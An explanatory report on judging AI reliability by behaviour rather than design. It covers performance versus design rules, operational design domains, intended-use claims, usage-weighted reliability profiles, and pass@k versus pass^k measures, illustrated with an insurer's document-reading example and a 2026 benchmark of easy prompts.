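# Evaluating where AI systems are reliable without prescribing their design, and comparing systems from different manufacturers

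## What design-agnostic evaluation is and what it has to show

Design-agnostic evaluation tests AI systems by what they do under stated conditions, regardless of the model, code or hardware inside. The evaluator sets requirements for behaviour and leaves the internal design to the manufacturer, the company that supplies the system. It is most useful when several manufacturers offer differently designed systems for the same work.

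Suppose an insurance company wants software to read its claim forms. One manufacturer offers a single large model that takes in a picture of the form and writes out the contents. Another offers a pipeline in which one program finds the boxes, another transcribes each box, and hand-written rules check the dates and sums. The insurer needs to know which forms it can trust each system with and which should still go to a clerk. Working out which design is better in principle would not tell it how many errors to expect from either.

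### Rules about performance and rules about design

The insurer could write a performance rule into the contract, requiring the system to misread fewer than 1 in 1,000 forms. Or it could write a design rule, requiring the system to use two independent networks and compare their answers. The design rule is easier to check, since an engineer can inspect the system and count the networks. But it works only if the insurer has guessed correctly that two networks make few mistakes, and it excludes a manufacturer whose single network makes fewer.

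Regulators have argued for decades over whether to prescribe designs or outcomes. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop of US officials and academics, defines a performance standard as one that fixes the outcome and leaves the means to the firm. The drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), two international standards bodies, illustrate the difference. "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement. A performance requirement sets stability and strength tests, which a table with three steel legs might pass. Under these rules, writers of standards are to use the performance form whenever possible. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* puts much the same duty on governments that write technical regulations.

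A rule can be phrased in terms of performance and still leave little choice of design. Coglianese and colleagues describe a spectrum that includes performance requirements so narrow (on one pump in an industrial process, for example) that the firm has hardly any choice left. An AI equivalent would be "the second network agrees with the first on 99% of forms". This rule is about measured behaviour, but only a system with two networks could satisfy it. A better check than the wording is whether a system built completely differently could take the test at all. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a set of electrical engineering tasks for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools), meets this condition because a participant only has to read a task file and write a solution file. Code then recomputes the physical quantities and checks the solution against the operating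 limits.

A performance rule also has to be testable. The ISO/IEC rules bar phrases such as "sufficiently strong", as well as any reliability requirement that no known test can check reasonably quickly. A manufacturer's guarantee can't replace such a test. "Accurate enough for claims handling" fails this standard, and even "fewer than 1 in 1,000" is incomplete until the rule specifies which forms are used, how they are scanned, and what counts as a misreading.

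### Prescribing, inspecting and having access

A design-agnostic evaluation does not prescribe how a system is built, but the evaluator may still look inside it. What an evaluator requires, what it chooses to examine and what it is able to see are separate matters. An insurer that accepts applications for any design, for example, can still ask to read the code and the manufacturer's own test records before it signs. Another insurer may choose not to inspect the system, perhaps because inspection is slow and its staff could not interpret what they found. A third may be unable to inspect it because the insurer can reach the system only over the internet, under terms that keep the model secret. That insurer has to rely on black-box tests, in which the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs.

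Rules for automated driving can set a standard of performance without prescribing a design. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles, which must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Siddartha Khastgir, an engineer whose research fed into the rules, calls their approach "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, also found that the draft mandates no specific technology.

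Yet the amount of inspection is large. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system over the vehicle's whole life, describe the roads, weather and traffic for which they intend it, and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities may ask for audits, demonstrations or further tests. What the draft lacked was numbers: Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in it, and a session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes the draft rules as relying less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring after sale. So a regime can leave the design free, look hard at the inside, and still set no figure for how well the product has to perform. (Nor is the design entirely free. Every vehicle must carry a data recorder, which is a design rule, though one that exists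 for the benefit of the people doing the checking.)

Other industries have made similar exceptions. Under the ISO/IEC rules, tests on the finished product are preferable to requirements on how the factory makes it, but some products, such as pressure vessels, also need their manufacturing process inspected.

### Why leave the design free

Designs change faster than rules do. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration admitted in the Federal Register (2026) that many of its standards specify hardware and test inputs that suited the 1970s or 1980s. Some of its test procedures do not fit a vehicle without traditional manual controls. AI architectures change much faster than car designs, so a rule that named a type of network would probably become outdated sooner.

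Manufacturers also rarely want outsiders to see how their systems work, and a design rule is of little use if the evaluator cannot check it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, says that most evaluators are likely to reach a system through an API (a software connection that sends requests to the system and returns its answers) and should prepare for confidentiality constraints. Evaluators can still test a rule about behaviour under these conditions.

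A design rule also favours whoever already builds that way. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, list fair competition and room for innovation among the potential benefits of performance standards. Fairness may matter most to a buyer comparing manufacturers, because a test that presupposes one manufacturer's method favours that manufacturer before any system is tested.

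However, performance tests can be complicated, expensive and slow, according to the ISO/IEC rules. Coglianese and colleagues report that some firms, particularly small ones, prefer exact instructions, and that a design standard may be better where the risk is high and existing technology already works well. They also report that almost no empirical studies have tested which kind of rule works better, so the general preference for performance rules rests more on argument than on data.

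The case for prescribing a proven design is currently weak for AI, because no architecture has a known error rate on handwritten claim forms. Several participants in the 2002 workshop noted that a prescriptive rule can sometimes be a "fig leaf" over uncertainty, because the performance it delivers may be unknown. An insurer that required two networks would still have to test their behaviour to find out whether the rule helped.

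### Capability, reliability and the system under test

Capability is what a system can do at least sometimes, while reliability is how consistently it performs correctly under stated conditions, over repeated use. A system that reads a smudged form correctly on four runs out of five has shown the capability, but an insurer that runs it once on each such form will get wrong readings for about a fifth of them.

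Accuracy and reliability can also improve at different speeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task in two sets, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service tasks. Accuracy rose substantially, while reliability, measured separately, rose only a little. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The gap may well be narrower or wider on other tasks, because the study used only two task sets and the customer service set had only 26 tasks without known errors. Even so, a manufacturer's rising accuracy scores don't by themselves show that its product's reliability has improved as much.

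Rabanser and colleagues caution that they ran each task set with a single scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, and that another scaffold might have produced quite different results. This matters to the insurer, which will never use a bare model. Singapore AISI distinguishes the model, which is the core engine, from the system, which is the complete product with its document search, filters and tools. The same weakness can appear as an invented historical fact in a model and as an invented refund policy in a customer service product. A model's high rank on a public leaderboard therefore guarantees little about a product that contains it. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural tests for agents, goes further and treats the agent and its environment together as the unit to evaluate.

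Design-agnostic evaluation therefore begins by specifying the system under test, which is everything the evaluator tests as one unit, including the model, its instructions, its tools and the surrounding software. If the manufacturer later swaps the model or rewrites the instructions, the insurer has a different system, and the old results may no longer hold for it.

### From a single score to a reliability profile

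Suppose the insurer tries both products on a month's forms and each misreads 5 in 1,000. The figures here are invented.

| Kind of form | Forms in the month | Misread by the single model | Misread by the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 8,000 | 40 | 4 |
| Handwritten | 2,000 | 10 | 46 |
| All | 10,000 | 50 | 50 |

The products have the same overall score, and both misread five times as many forms as the target of 1 in 1,000 allows. A buyer with only that score would reject both or choose at random. The results support a decision once they are broken down by region, meaning a part of the domain defined by features of the task or conditions. The pipeline misreads 1 typed form in 2,000, so the insurer can give it the typed forms and leave the handwritten ones to clerks. The single model does not meet the target in any region. The tie also depends on the mix of forms. If half of them were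 handwritten, the pipeline would misread about 118 a month and the single model still 50.

A reliability profile is a table of this kind with the uncertainty of each figure added. It gives a system's measured reliability in each region instead of a single score. The ISO/IEC rules allow something similar for complex products, where nobody could write exhaustive requirements. The supplier provides a list of performance data, and the standard specifies how to measure each value. The rules do not accept this for health and safety, because a list of figures without a required minimum would leave too much to the supplier.

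Rabanser and colleagues use "profile" to mean a breakdown by kind of dependability: whether an agent repeats its results, withstands disturbances, can predict when it is likely to fail, and keeps its failures mild. An evaluator can combine this with a breakdown by region by measuring each quality in every region. They also explain that an average is a poor guide because nobody can use accuracy alone to distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, and a buyer can plan around failures only when they are predictable.

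A profile gives buyers figures to judge a system by, but they must decide for themselves how good is good enough. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that produces AI benchmarks, asks whether 80 percent would be enough for a life-critical system, and how many customer service mistakes a company would tolerate for a lower cost per call.

### When good test behaviour does not carry over to use

Design-agnostic evaluation assumes that a system behaves in use much as it does in the test. Volkswagen's diesel engines are the standard counterexample. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, describe how the company programmed the engines to meet the emissions standard in the laboratory and then switch modes on the road, where they emitted more than 40 times the permitted pollution. The deception lasted nearly seven years. US regulators had settled a similar case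 with makers of heavy truck engines in the 1990s.

A test can mislead even when nobody cheats. Coglianese's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, in The Regulatory Review, also describes early American airbags, which passed a mandatory crash test that used dummies the size of an average man. The airbags then killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. In AI evaluation terms, the test had left out a region of the domain. The insurer would make the same mistake if it tested only clean scans.

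A small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagen cars on the road, and those tests exposed the software. They were also tests of behaviour, but under conditions closer to use. However, the law had already banned "defeat devices", and that rule, which Volkswagen seems to have broken, is about the inside of the car. The case therefore supports both more realistic tests and keeping some rules about internals in a regime that otherwise judges by results. People disagree about how much evidence from inside an AI system can add to tests of its outputs.

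Rare disasters are harder to evaluate. Coglianese and colleagues note that regulators can watch a smokestack continuously but cannot directly measure performance on events such as a reactor accident, so they have to predict it from models that rest on assumptions. Evaluators can test directly whether a system meets a target of 1 misread form in 1,000, but they may not be able to do so for a target of one fatal error in many millions of uses.

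### The steps from a domain to a comparison

For the insurer, an evaluator has to show on which kinds of form each system stays below 1 error in 1,000, on which it does not, and on which there is too little evidence to tell. The evaluator first describes the domain, including the types of form, the quality of the scans, the handwriting, and how often each occurs in real use. The evaluator then runs trials, each of which is one run of the system on one task, and uses the results to infer what the true error rate could be. Small samples can mislead, because a system that misreads 1 form in 100, ten times the insurer's limit, still has about a 13% chance of reading 200 forms without a mistake.

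When the system misreads forms, the evaluator looks for what those forms have in common, because the insurer can send a kind of form to its clerks only if someone can describe that kind beforehand. The comparison between manufacturers builds on this work, and it is fair only if both systems are tested on equivalent forms under the same conditions and with the same scoring. A second insurer can use the results only if evaluators also share standards for describing domains, running trials and reporting findings. Singapore AISI lists this among the unsolved problems, noting that test results for whole systems depend so heavily on context that they are difficult to compare across deployments.

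## Describing the domain in which reliability is claimed

An insurer cannot test a manufacturer's claim that its document reader is "99.9% reliable" unless the manufacturer says which documents the claim covers. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the American National Standards Institute's definition of software reliability as the probability of operation without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. Under this definition, reliability is undefined until someone specifies the environment.

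"Failure" needs a definition too. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes it as a departure from behaviour that is explicitly specified or implicitly expected. Implicit expectations are a poor basis for a contract. If a customer writes "3/4" and the system returns 4 March where the insurer expected 3 April, the two companies may disagree about whether the system misread the date.

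The domain is the set of tasks and conditions for which someone claims reliability. Automated driving and medicine each have an established method of describing a domain, and neither method depends much on the product's internal design.

### Operating conditions in automated driving

Engineers call the domain of a driving system its operational design domain, or ODD. The most widely used definition comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces it. An ODD is the set of operating conditions for which the manufacturer designed a driving system or one of its features. It describes roads, weather and traffic rather than software, despite the word "design" in its name.

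One car can have several operational design domains (ODDs). ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically equivalent to J3016, gives the example of a feature that drives by itself in dense motorway traffic and hands control back to a person when the traffic clears. A parking feature in the same car would have a different ODD, so a single reliability figure for the car would mix the two.

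ISO 34503, a standard that ISO (2023) published for writing ODDs, sorts conditions under three headings:

- **Scenery** is whatever does not move, such as the type of road, its lanes, signs and surface, junctions and roadworks.
- **Environmental conditions** include rain, snow, wind, temperature, airborne particles, light and data connections.
- **Dynamic elements** are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

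An ODD written this way can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in combination with others. Its boundaries should be objective.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which covers its robotaxis in California, is short by comparison. Within a mapped area, the domain includes every type of road a ride-hailing car can reach, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. The same description applies to two vehicle models, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai.

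"Widespread" is a weak point, because two evaluators could disagree about a street that is half covered in snow. Waymo's own *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes snow as a spectrum of conditions. A testable boundary would give a depth and the share of the lane that is covered. This matters now because Waymo has opened driverless rides in Denver. The city averages about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with under five in Nashville, previously the coldest city in the service, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

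Waymo also reserves the right to restrict its cars further at certain times or in certain weather. The ODD is therefore an outer limit, and the company's driving record is evidence only about the conditions in which it chose to drive.

ISO distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the conditions a vehicle will actually meet where it operates, such as those of Denver in winter. If the target domain extends beyond the ODD, the vehicle needs a way to detect that it has left its ODD and fall back to something safe, such as stopping.

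The target domain is the better starting point for comparing manufacturers, because it is the same for every system. ISO gives the example of a city council that writes a domain description into its specification for an automated transport service. The insurer can do the same for its documents. If each manufacturer writes its own description instead, the results may not be comparable. OpenODC's *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions*, a project that collects such descriptions, reports that every carmaker uses its own format, which prevents like-for-like comparison. ASAM's *OpenODD* (2025) is one remedy, a machine-readable format that does not depend on any manufacturer's technology. *Incorporating the Scenario-Based Framework Underpinned by Operational Design Domain* (2025) reports that open-source driving software has no clear domain description, so its users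 have to rely on subjective assumptions.

### Intended use in medicine

Medical regulators ask for a statement of intended use. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), lists seven elements: the medical purpose, the disease, the patients, the users, the setting, the contraindications (cases in which nobody should use the device), and the software's function, including its inputs and outputs. Two otherwise identical products count as different devices if their intended contexts differ.

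Whether a product counts as a medical device can depend on the claim. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) notes that software that only transcribes clinical notes would probably fall outside the US regulator's oversight, but the same software could come under it if it suggested diagnoses.

MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023), guidance from the UK medicines and devices regulator, shows how to make a vague claim testable. A fictional manufacturer says that its product monitors disease in "patients with diabetes" and signals when they need a referral, but its training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. In the rewritten claim, trained optometrists use the software with named scanners to help identify stage 1 diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes. The software finds at least 97% of cases and correctly clears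 at least 88% of people without the disease. An evaluator can now tell which patients to include in the test.

In this example, the manufacturer knew where to set the limits of the domain because it knew its training data. An outside evaluator who cannot see that data would have to test the system on younger patients and people with type 1 diabetes to learn whether its performance drops.

If a manufacturer does not fully specify the patients, the MHRA assumes the largest population the wording allows, and the evidence must then cover all of it. That gives manufacturers a reason to state their limits. An insurer could use the same rule in its contract, so that "documents" without qualification means everything a customer might send.

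### Weighting regions by use

A description of the domain lists the tasks that can occur but not how often they occur. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed the operational profile to add those frequencies. Musa and Ackerman (1989) define it in *Quantifying Software Validation* as the inputs a program receives and their relative frequencies. In slides by Musa (1999), the profile of a telephone system starts with answered voice calls without a pager (18% of use), unanswered voice calls without a pager (17%) and fax calls (15%).

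For AI systems it is usually easier to give a share to each region than to each input. Suppose the domain divides into n regions that do not overlap and leave no gaps. Let w₁ be the share of real use that falls in the first region, and r₁ the probability that the system performs correctly on a task drawn at random from that region. Overall reliability is then

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where the shares add up to 1. The formula explains why the insurer's two products could tie on one mix of forms and differ widely on another. The r values had not changed, only the weights.

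The evaluator can also put new shares into the formula without running new tests if the mix of documents changes, provided that each region still contains the same sort of documents.

The shares can come from logs or from a sample of past documents. Where no figures are available, Musa and Ackerman suggest special studies of existing systems. In their approach to acceptance tests, the buyer and supplier agree on a profile and draw the test runs from it at random. When comparing several manufacturers, the buyer should fix one profile for all of them before anyone sees results, since a supplier would otherwise have an incentive to argue for the mix that suits its product.

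R is the chance of success on a single task, so the chance of completing m independent tasks without a failure is R^m. If R is 99.9% for reading one document, the chance of reading 1,000 documents without a mistake is about 37%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define the reliability of language models over a number of future tasks in this way. They assume that each task starts in a fresh session, which is not true of an agent that carries memory from one task to the next.

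The weighted sum counts all failures equally, although a wrong payment amount costs the insurer more than a misspelt street. Musa and Ackerman handle this by sorting failures into severity classes, each of which can have its own limit.

### A worked example

Suppose the insurer starts with the phrase "reads customers' documents". The evaluator turns this phrase into four features and states where the domain ends for each one.

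| Feature | Inside the domain | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English, Spanish, French | Any other language |
| Writing | Printed, handwritten, both | No writing, such as a photograph of damage |
| Image quality (dots per inch) | High (300 or more), medium (200–299), low (100–199) | Below 100, or part of the page missing |
| Length | 1 page, 2–5 pages, 6–20 pages | More than 20 pages |

A clerk can work out each of these before any system reads the document, and none of them refers to how a system works. A limit of "8,000 tokens" would be less neutral. Tokens are the pieces a language model divides text into, and models differ in how they divide it, so the same letter could be inside the domain for one product and outside it for another. Resolution is a crude measure of image quality, because a high-resolution photograph can still be blurred, but two evaluators will get the same number.

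The "outside" column should also state what the system must do, which here is to pass the document to a clerk. ISO considers it important to test driving systems outside their ODD as well as inside it. The insurer should likewise include some Portuguese letters in the test, to see whether the system passes them to a clerk or treats them as misspelled Spanish.

Four features with three levels each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, which is too many for most readers of a report. The evaluator merges them into four regions, counting high and medium resolution as "clear" and any document with handwriting as "handwritten". Of last month's 10,400 documents, 400 fell outside the domain. The other 10,000 are divided as follows, and these figures are also invented.

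| Region | Share of use | Reliability | Expected misreadings per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, clear | 0.70 | 0.9995 | 3.5 |
| Printed, low resolution | 0.15 | 0.998 | 3 |
| Handwritten, clear | 0.10 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Handwritten, low resolution | 0.05 | 0.92 | 40 |
| Whole domain | 1.00 | 0.99435 | 56.5 |

Low-resolution handwriting makes up 5% of the documents and 71% of the misreadings. If the insurer sends all handwriting to clerks, the system makes 6.5 mistakes in 8,500 documents, or about 0.8 in 1,000. That meets the target of fewer than 1 in 1,000, though the software is the same. A reliability figure should therefore always appear next to the share of work it covers, because a manufacturer can raise the figure by reducing that share.

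The system still fails on 2 in 1,000 low-resolution printed documents. They pass only because the clear ones lower the average failure rate. This is acceptable only if the insurer set its limit for the average document rather than for every region, and the contract should specify which.

### When regions multiply

Every new feature multiplies the number of combinations. A fifth feature with three levels would raise it from 81 to 243, and ten such features would give 59,049. Musa and Ackerman made the same point about ordinary software in 1989, writing that all but the most trivial programs have many orders of magnitude more possible inputs than anyone could test.

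Combinatorial coverage is one way to limit the number of combinations to test. The evaluator chooses test cases so that every pair of levels from different features appears together at least once, without covering every full combination. For the insurer's four features, nine kinds of document are enough.

| Language | Writing | Image quality | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Printed | High | 1 page |
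| English | Handwritten | Medium | 6–20 pages |
| English | Both | Low | 2–5 pages |
| Spanish | Printed | Medium | 2–5 pages |
| Spanish | Handwritten | Low | 1 page |
| Spanish | Both | High | 6–20 pages |
| French | Printed | Low | 6–20 pages |
| French | Handwritten | High | 2–5 pages |
| French | Both | Medium | 1 page |

Every two columns contain all nine pairs of levels. This takes at least nine rows, because language and writing alone form nine pairs and each row covers only one of them. The reduction grows quickly with the number of features. Thirteen features with three levels each have about 1.6 million combinations, but 15 well-chosen rows cover every pair.

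Pairwise coverage works well when failures depend on one feature or on two together, but it can miss a failure that depends on three. Any three of these features have 27 combinations of levels, and the table contains only nine of them, so a system that fails only on high-resolution handwritten Spanish would pass. Covering all the combinations for every set of three features would take at least 27 rows.

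AI systems often fail on some documents of a given kind but not on others. A system that misreads 1 in 50 handwritten French letters will probably read a single test letter correctly, so an evaluator should collect many documents for each of the nine rows. The rows reduce the number of combinations to sample, but not the number of trials needed to support a claim about any one combination. They also do not help with a feature that nobody thought to list, which an evaluator can find only by studying the failures.

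### Systems with open-ended uses

The insurer could write its table because it knew what the system was for. A general-purpose language model may be asked to summarise a contract, then fix a program, then answer a question about a rash. Nobody can list the features of all its tasks, and the mix of tasks differs from user to user. Level 5 driving automation, the highest level, is a similar case because the car could drive everywhere. ISO calls the operational design domain (ODD) at that level unlimited and aims its standard mainly at Levels 3 and 4.

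A narrow product does not fully avoid this problem if it contains a general model. The MHRA warns in *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) that the behaviour of systems based on language models can shift significantly without explicit design changes, and that without guardrails they may operate beyond their intended purpose. The insurer's letter-reading system, for example, might answer a legal question it finds in a customer's letter. Describing a domain does not confine the system to it, which is another reason to test outside that domain.

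One option is to make separate claims about many narrow domains, such as translating business letters or correcting Python code. Each domain can have its own features, regions and pass mark, and systems from several manufacturers can take the same test. However, these claims don't cover uses that fall between the domains, and no number of them establishes that a system is "reliable in general". Similarly, MHRA considers evidence for only some of the parts insufficient when a product bundles several functions, such as predictors of sepsis and cardiac arrest sold together as one triage product.

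Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues connect domains in a hierarchy, with law and coding at the upper level and coding divided into languages such as Python and C++. Each level has usage shares. A Python developer can then look up the figure for Python, a programmer who uses several languages the figure for coding, and the model's manufacturer the total. Results in Python can also inform the estimate for C++, given a suitable statistical model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave the choice of hierarchy to the assessor. The total is the least useful figure for a buyer because it depends on an average mix of tasks that may not match anyone's actual use.

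The remaining option is to limit the claim to one deployment, such as one insurer's documents processed by one version of the software. This is close to what Singapore AISI recommends for testing whole systems, and it lets the evaluator use real shares and conditions. But a second insurer with older customers and more handwriting can't simply adopt the result, and a manufacturer with a thousand customers can't repeat the evaluation for each.

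The claim about one deployment is the strongest of the three for deciding whether to buy a system, but narrow shared domains are better for comparing many manufacturers. A buyer can use both. If a shared test reports each region separately, the buyer can weight the results by its own usage shares and then check the outcome on a smaller sample of its own documents.

### How a test set can fail to represent its domain

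A careful description is of little use if the test documents don't match it. A mismatch in proportions is the easiest to correct. Of 500 documents drawn in proportion to use, only about 25 would be low-resolution handwriting, too few to estimate reliability well in the worst region. The evaluator can collect more of them, as long as the overall figure weights each kind of document by its share in actual use. Otherwise, the extra difficult documents make the system look worse than it will be in use. Musa and Ackerman describe a similar effect when testers leave out repetitive cases to save time. In their example, the failure rate in testing was twice the rate expected in operation.

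Weighting cannot compensate for a region with no documents, or with only unusual ones. An MHRA case study describes software that helps general practitioners detect gall bladder cancer in adults aged 18 to 70. Specialists at a single centre of excellence had made the ultrasound images on one type of machine. More than 80% of the patients were women, and the patients' ages ranged from 43 to 79. The manufacturer had never tested the software with general practitioners or with the scanners they commonly use. It lost two years to a further clinical investigation and had to narrow its claim to patients aged 45 to 75.

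The single type of machine may be the most instructive detail, because a model can learn features of one scanner or hospital instead of the disease, and a test with images from the same source would not expose this. In draft guidance quoted by MedTech Dive, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends as a starting point that validation data sufficiently represent the intended patients.

A test can also use the wrong kind of task. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to test a medical documentation system on summaries of conversations between clinicians and patients, not on multiple-choice questions. The test should also include requests worded the way people really word them, such as those that only imply what the person wants. Public benchmarks often fall short of this. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues accept them for ranking models on fixed tasks but not as evidence of reliability, particularly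 when the distribution of users' tasks differs from the benchmark's.

The insurer's own archive is a convenient source of test documents because clerks have already typed in the correct contents. But the archive may lack the letters that clerks could not read and sent back, which are probably among the hardest for software too. It may also be out of date if customers have since moved from scanners to phone cameras.

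A random sample of the documents now arriving, taken before anyone sorts them, avoids most of these problems. Apart from chance variation, it has the real mix of features, including those nobody listed. But the insurer has to pay clerks to establish the correct contents of each document, and the sample represents only that insurer's customers in the weeks it was taken.

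## Measuring reliability from a system's behaviour

Suppose the evaluator gives a document-reading system 1,000 of the insurer's documents, one try each, and the system reads 80% of them correctly. The 80% estimates how often the system will be right on similar documents. It doesn't show whether the system would misread the same documents on a second try, or whether a slightly crooked scan would have changed the result. To find out, the evaluator has to test the same documents again, both unchanged and with small variations.

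### Repeating each task

Two systems with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. For example, System A might always misread the same fifth of a set of documents and always read the rest correctly, while System B has an 80% chance of reading each document correctly on every attempt.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One try succeeds (pass@1) | 80% | 80% |
| At least one of four tries succeeds (pass@4) | 80% | 99.8% |
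| All four tries succeed (pass^4) | 80% | 41% |

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials on a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k suits work in which something can pick out a good attempt, such as automated tests that reject faulty code. Pass^k suits recurring tasks that need a correct answer every time, such as answering a refund question that hundreds of customers ask.

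An insurer that reads each document only once will get 20% of them wrong with either system, so neither measure changes its expected error rate, but the two systems need different remedies. With System A, someone can look for what the misread documents have in common and send that kind to clerks, but reading every document twice would not help. System B's mistakes have nothing in common, but the insurer could read every document twice and send clerks those on which the two readings differ. About a third of all documents would then go to clerks, and at most 6% of the documents the insurer accepted would contain an error.

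Nobody knows the true probabilities in advance, so the evaluator estimates them. Suppose a system gets c of n runs on a task right, and let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The standard estimators are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If k of the recorded runs are drawn at random, pass@k is the probability that at least one is a success, and pass^k is the probability that all of them are. For a system that succeeds on 5 of 6 runs, pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the six runs must include a success. There are 15 ways to choose four runs and only 5 of them avoid the failure, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

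The estimator above is right on average over many tasks, but it is crude on a single task, because with six runs pass^4 can only come out as 100%, 33%, 7% or 0%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power instead gives 48%. That method is too high on average, because the fourth power raises the estimate more after lucky runs than it lowers it after unlucky ones.

The requirement can also cover several versions of a task. If a "family" contains four closely related prompts and the system gets 5 of 6 runs (83%) right on each, the estimated chance of four correct runs is 1/3 for each prompt and (1/3)⁴, or about 1%, for all four prompts.

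### An exam of easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, applied these measures to questions that most people can answer. Their test has 544 prompts, in 136 families of four. They ran 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic six times on each prompt, without tools. In one prompt, models are given a picture of coffee mugs and have to count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, they have to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

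The researchers began with social media posts about elementary mistakes by new models and used 500 pilot prompts to distinguish 23 skills. They then wrote new prompts for each skill. Each prompt had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four runs: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For each prompt that passed, they wrote variants with different names, a different order of clauses or a changed picture, and kept only those that also caused a failure. By then the panel of models also included Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8.

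Four people tried each original prompt using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The researchers kept the 251 families whose original prompt was solved by at least three of the four. An audit then removed 115 of these, almost half, for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar faults. An evaluator who skipped the audit could easily have blamed the models for errors caused by faulty questions.

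On the original prompts that remained, people were right 90.8% of the time. The best models now beat that on a single try, but the comparison is loose because the models also answered the variants. Nobody measured how often a person would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each. If people made mistakes at random on 9.2% of attempts, they would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time. They would do better if their mistakes cluster on a few prompts. Still, people might not pass the strictest version of this test, even though its prompts are easy for them.

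Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers by comparing each with a reference answer or a list of requirements. To audit the grading, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2, a competitor's model, review the rejected answers. It flagged 3% of them as possibly correct, or about 0.3% of all 58,752 runs. Because the audit covered only rejected answers, it could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. Grading mistakes also affect scores more here than in an ordinary accuracy test. One wrongly rejected answer in six lowers a prompt's pass^4 from 100% to 33%, which also lowers its family's score.

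### Results of the exam

The top five models answer 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but average 85.8% when every run in a family has to succeed. The table shows five of the 18 models, each at its highest tested reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers).

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 (all 16 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
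| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small differences between systems on a single try become large over 16 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 over 16 runs.

Kelly and colleagues also report a family pass@4, the chance that at least one of the 16 runs succeeds. It is 98.5% or higher for every model in the main comparison. They conclude from this that leading models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of capability. But the measure is lenient, because a model that can never solve one of the four prompts still gets full credit for the family if it solves any of the other three.

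The scores for single prompts are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra solves 97.9% of the 544 prompts at least once in four runs and 97.5% in all four, so its failures are almost all consistent. It resembles System A, since it never solves about 11 of the prompts and running it again would hardly help. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much closer to System B, solving 83.6% at least once but only 52.6% every time. Across the 18 models, prompts that a model never solved account for roughly half of the shortfall in family pass^4, and prompts it solved in only some runs account for the rest.

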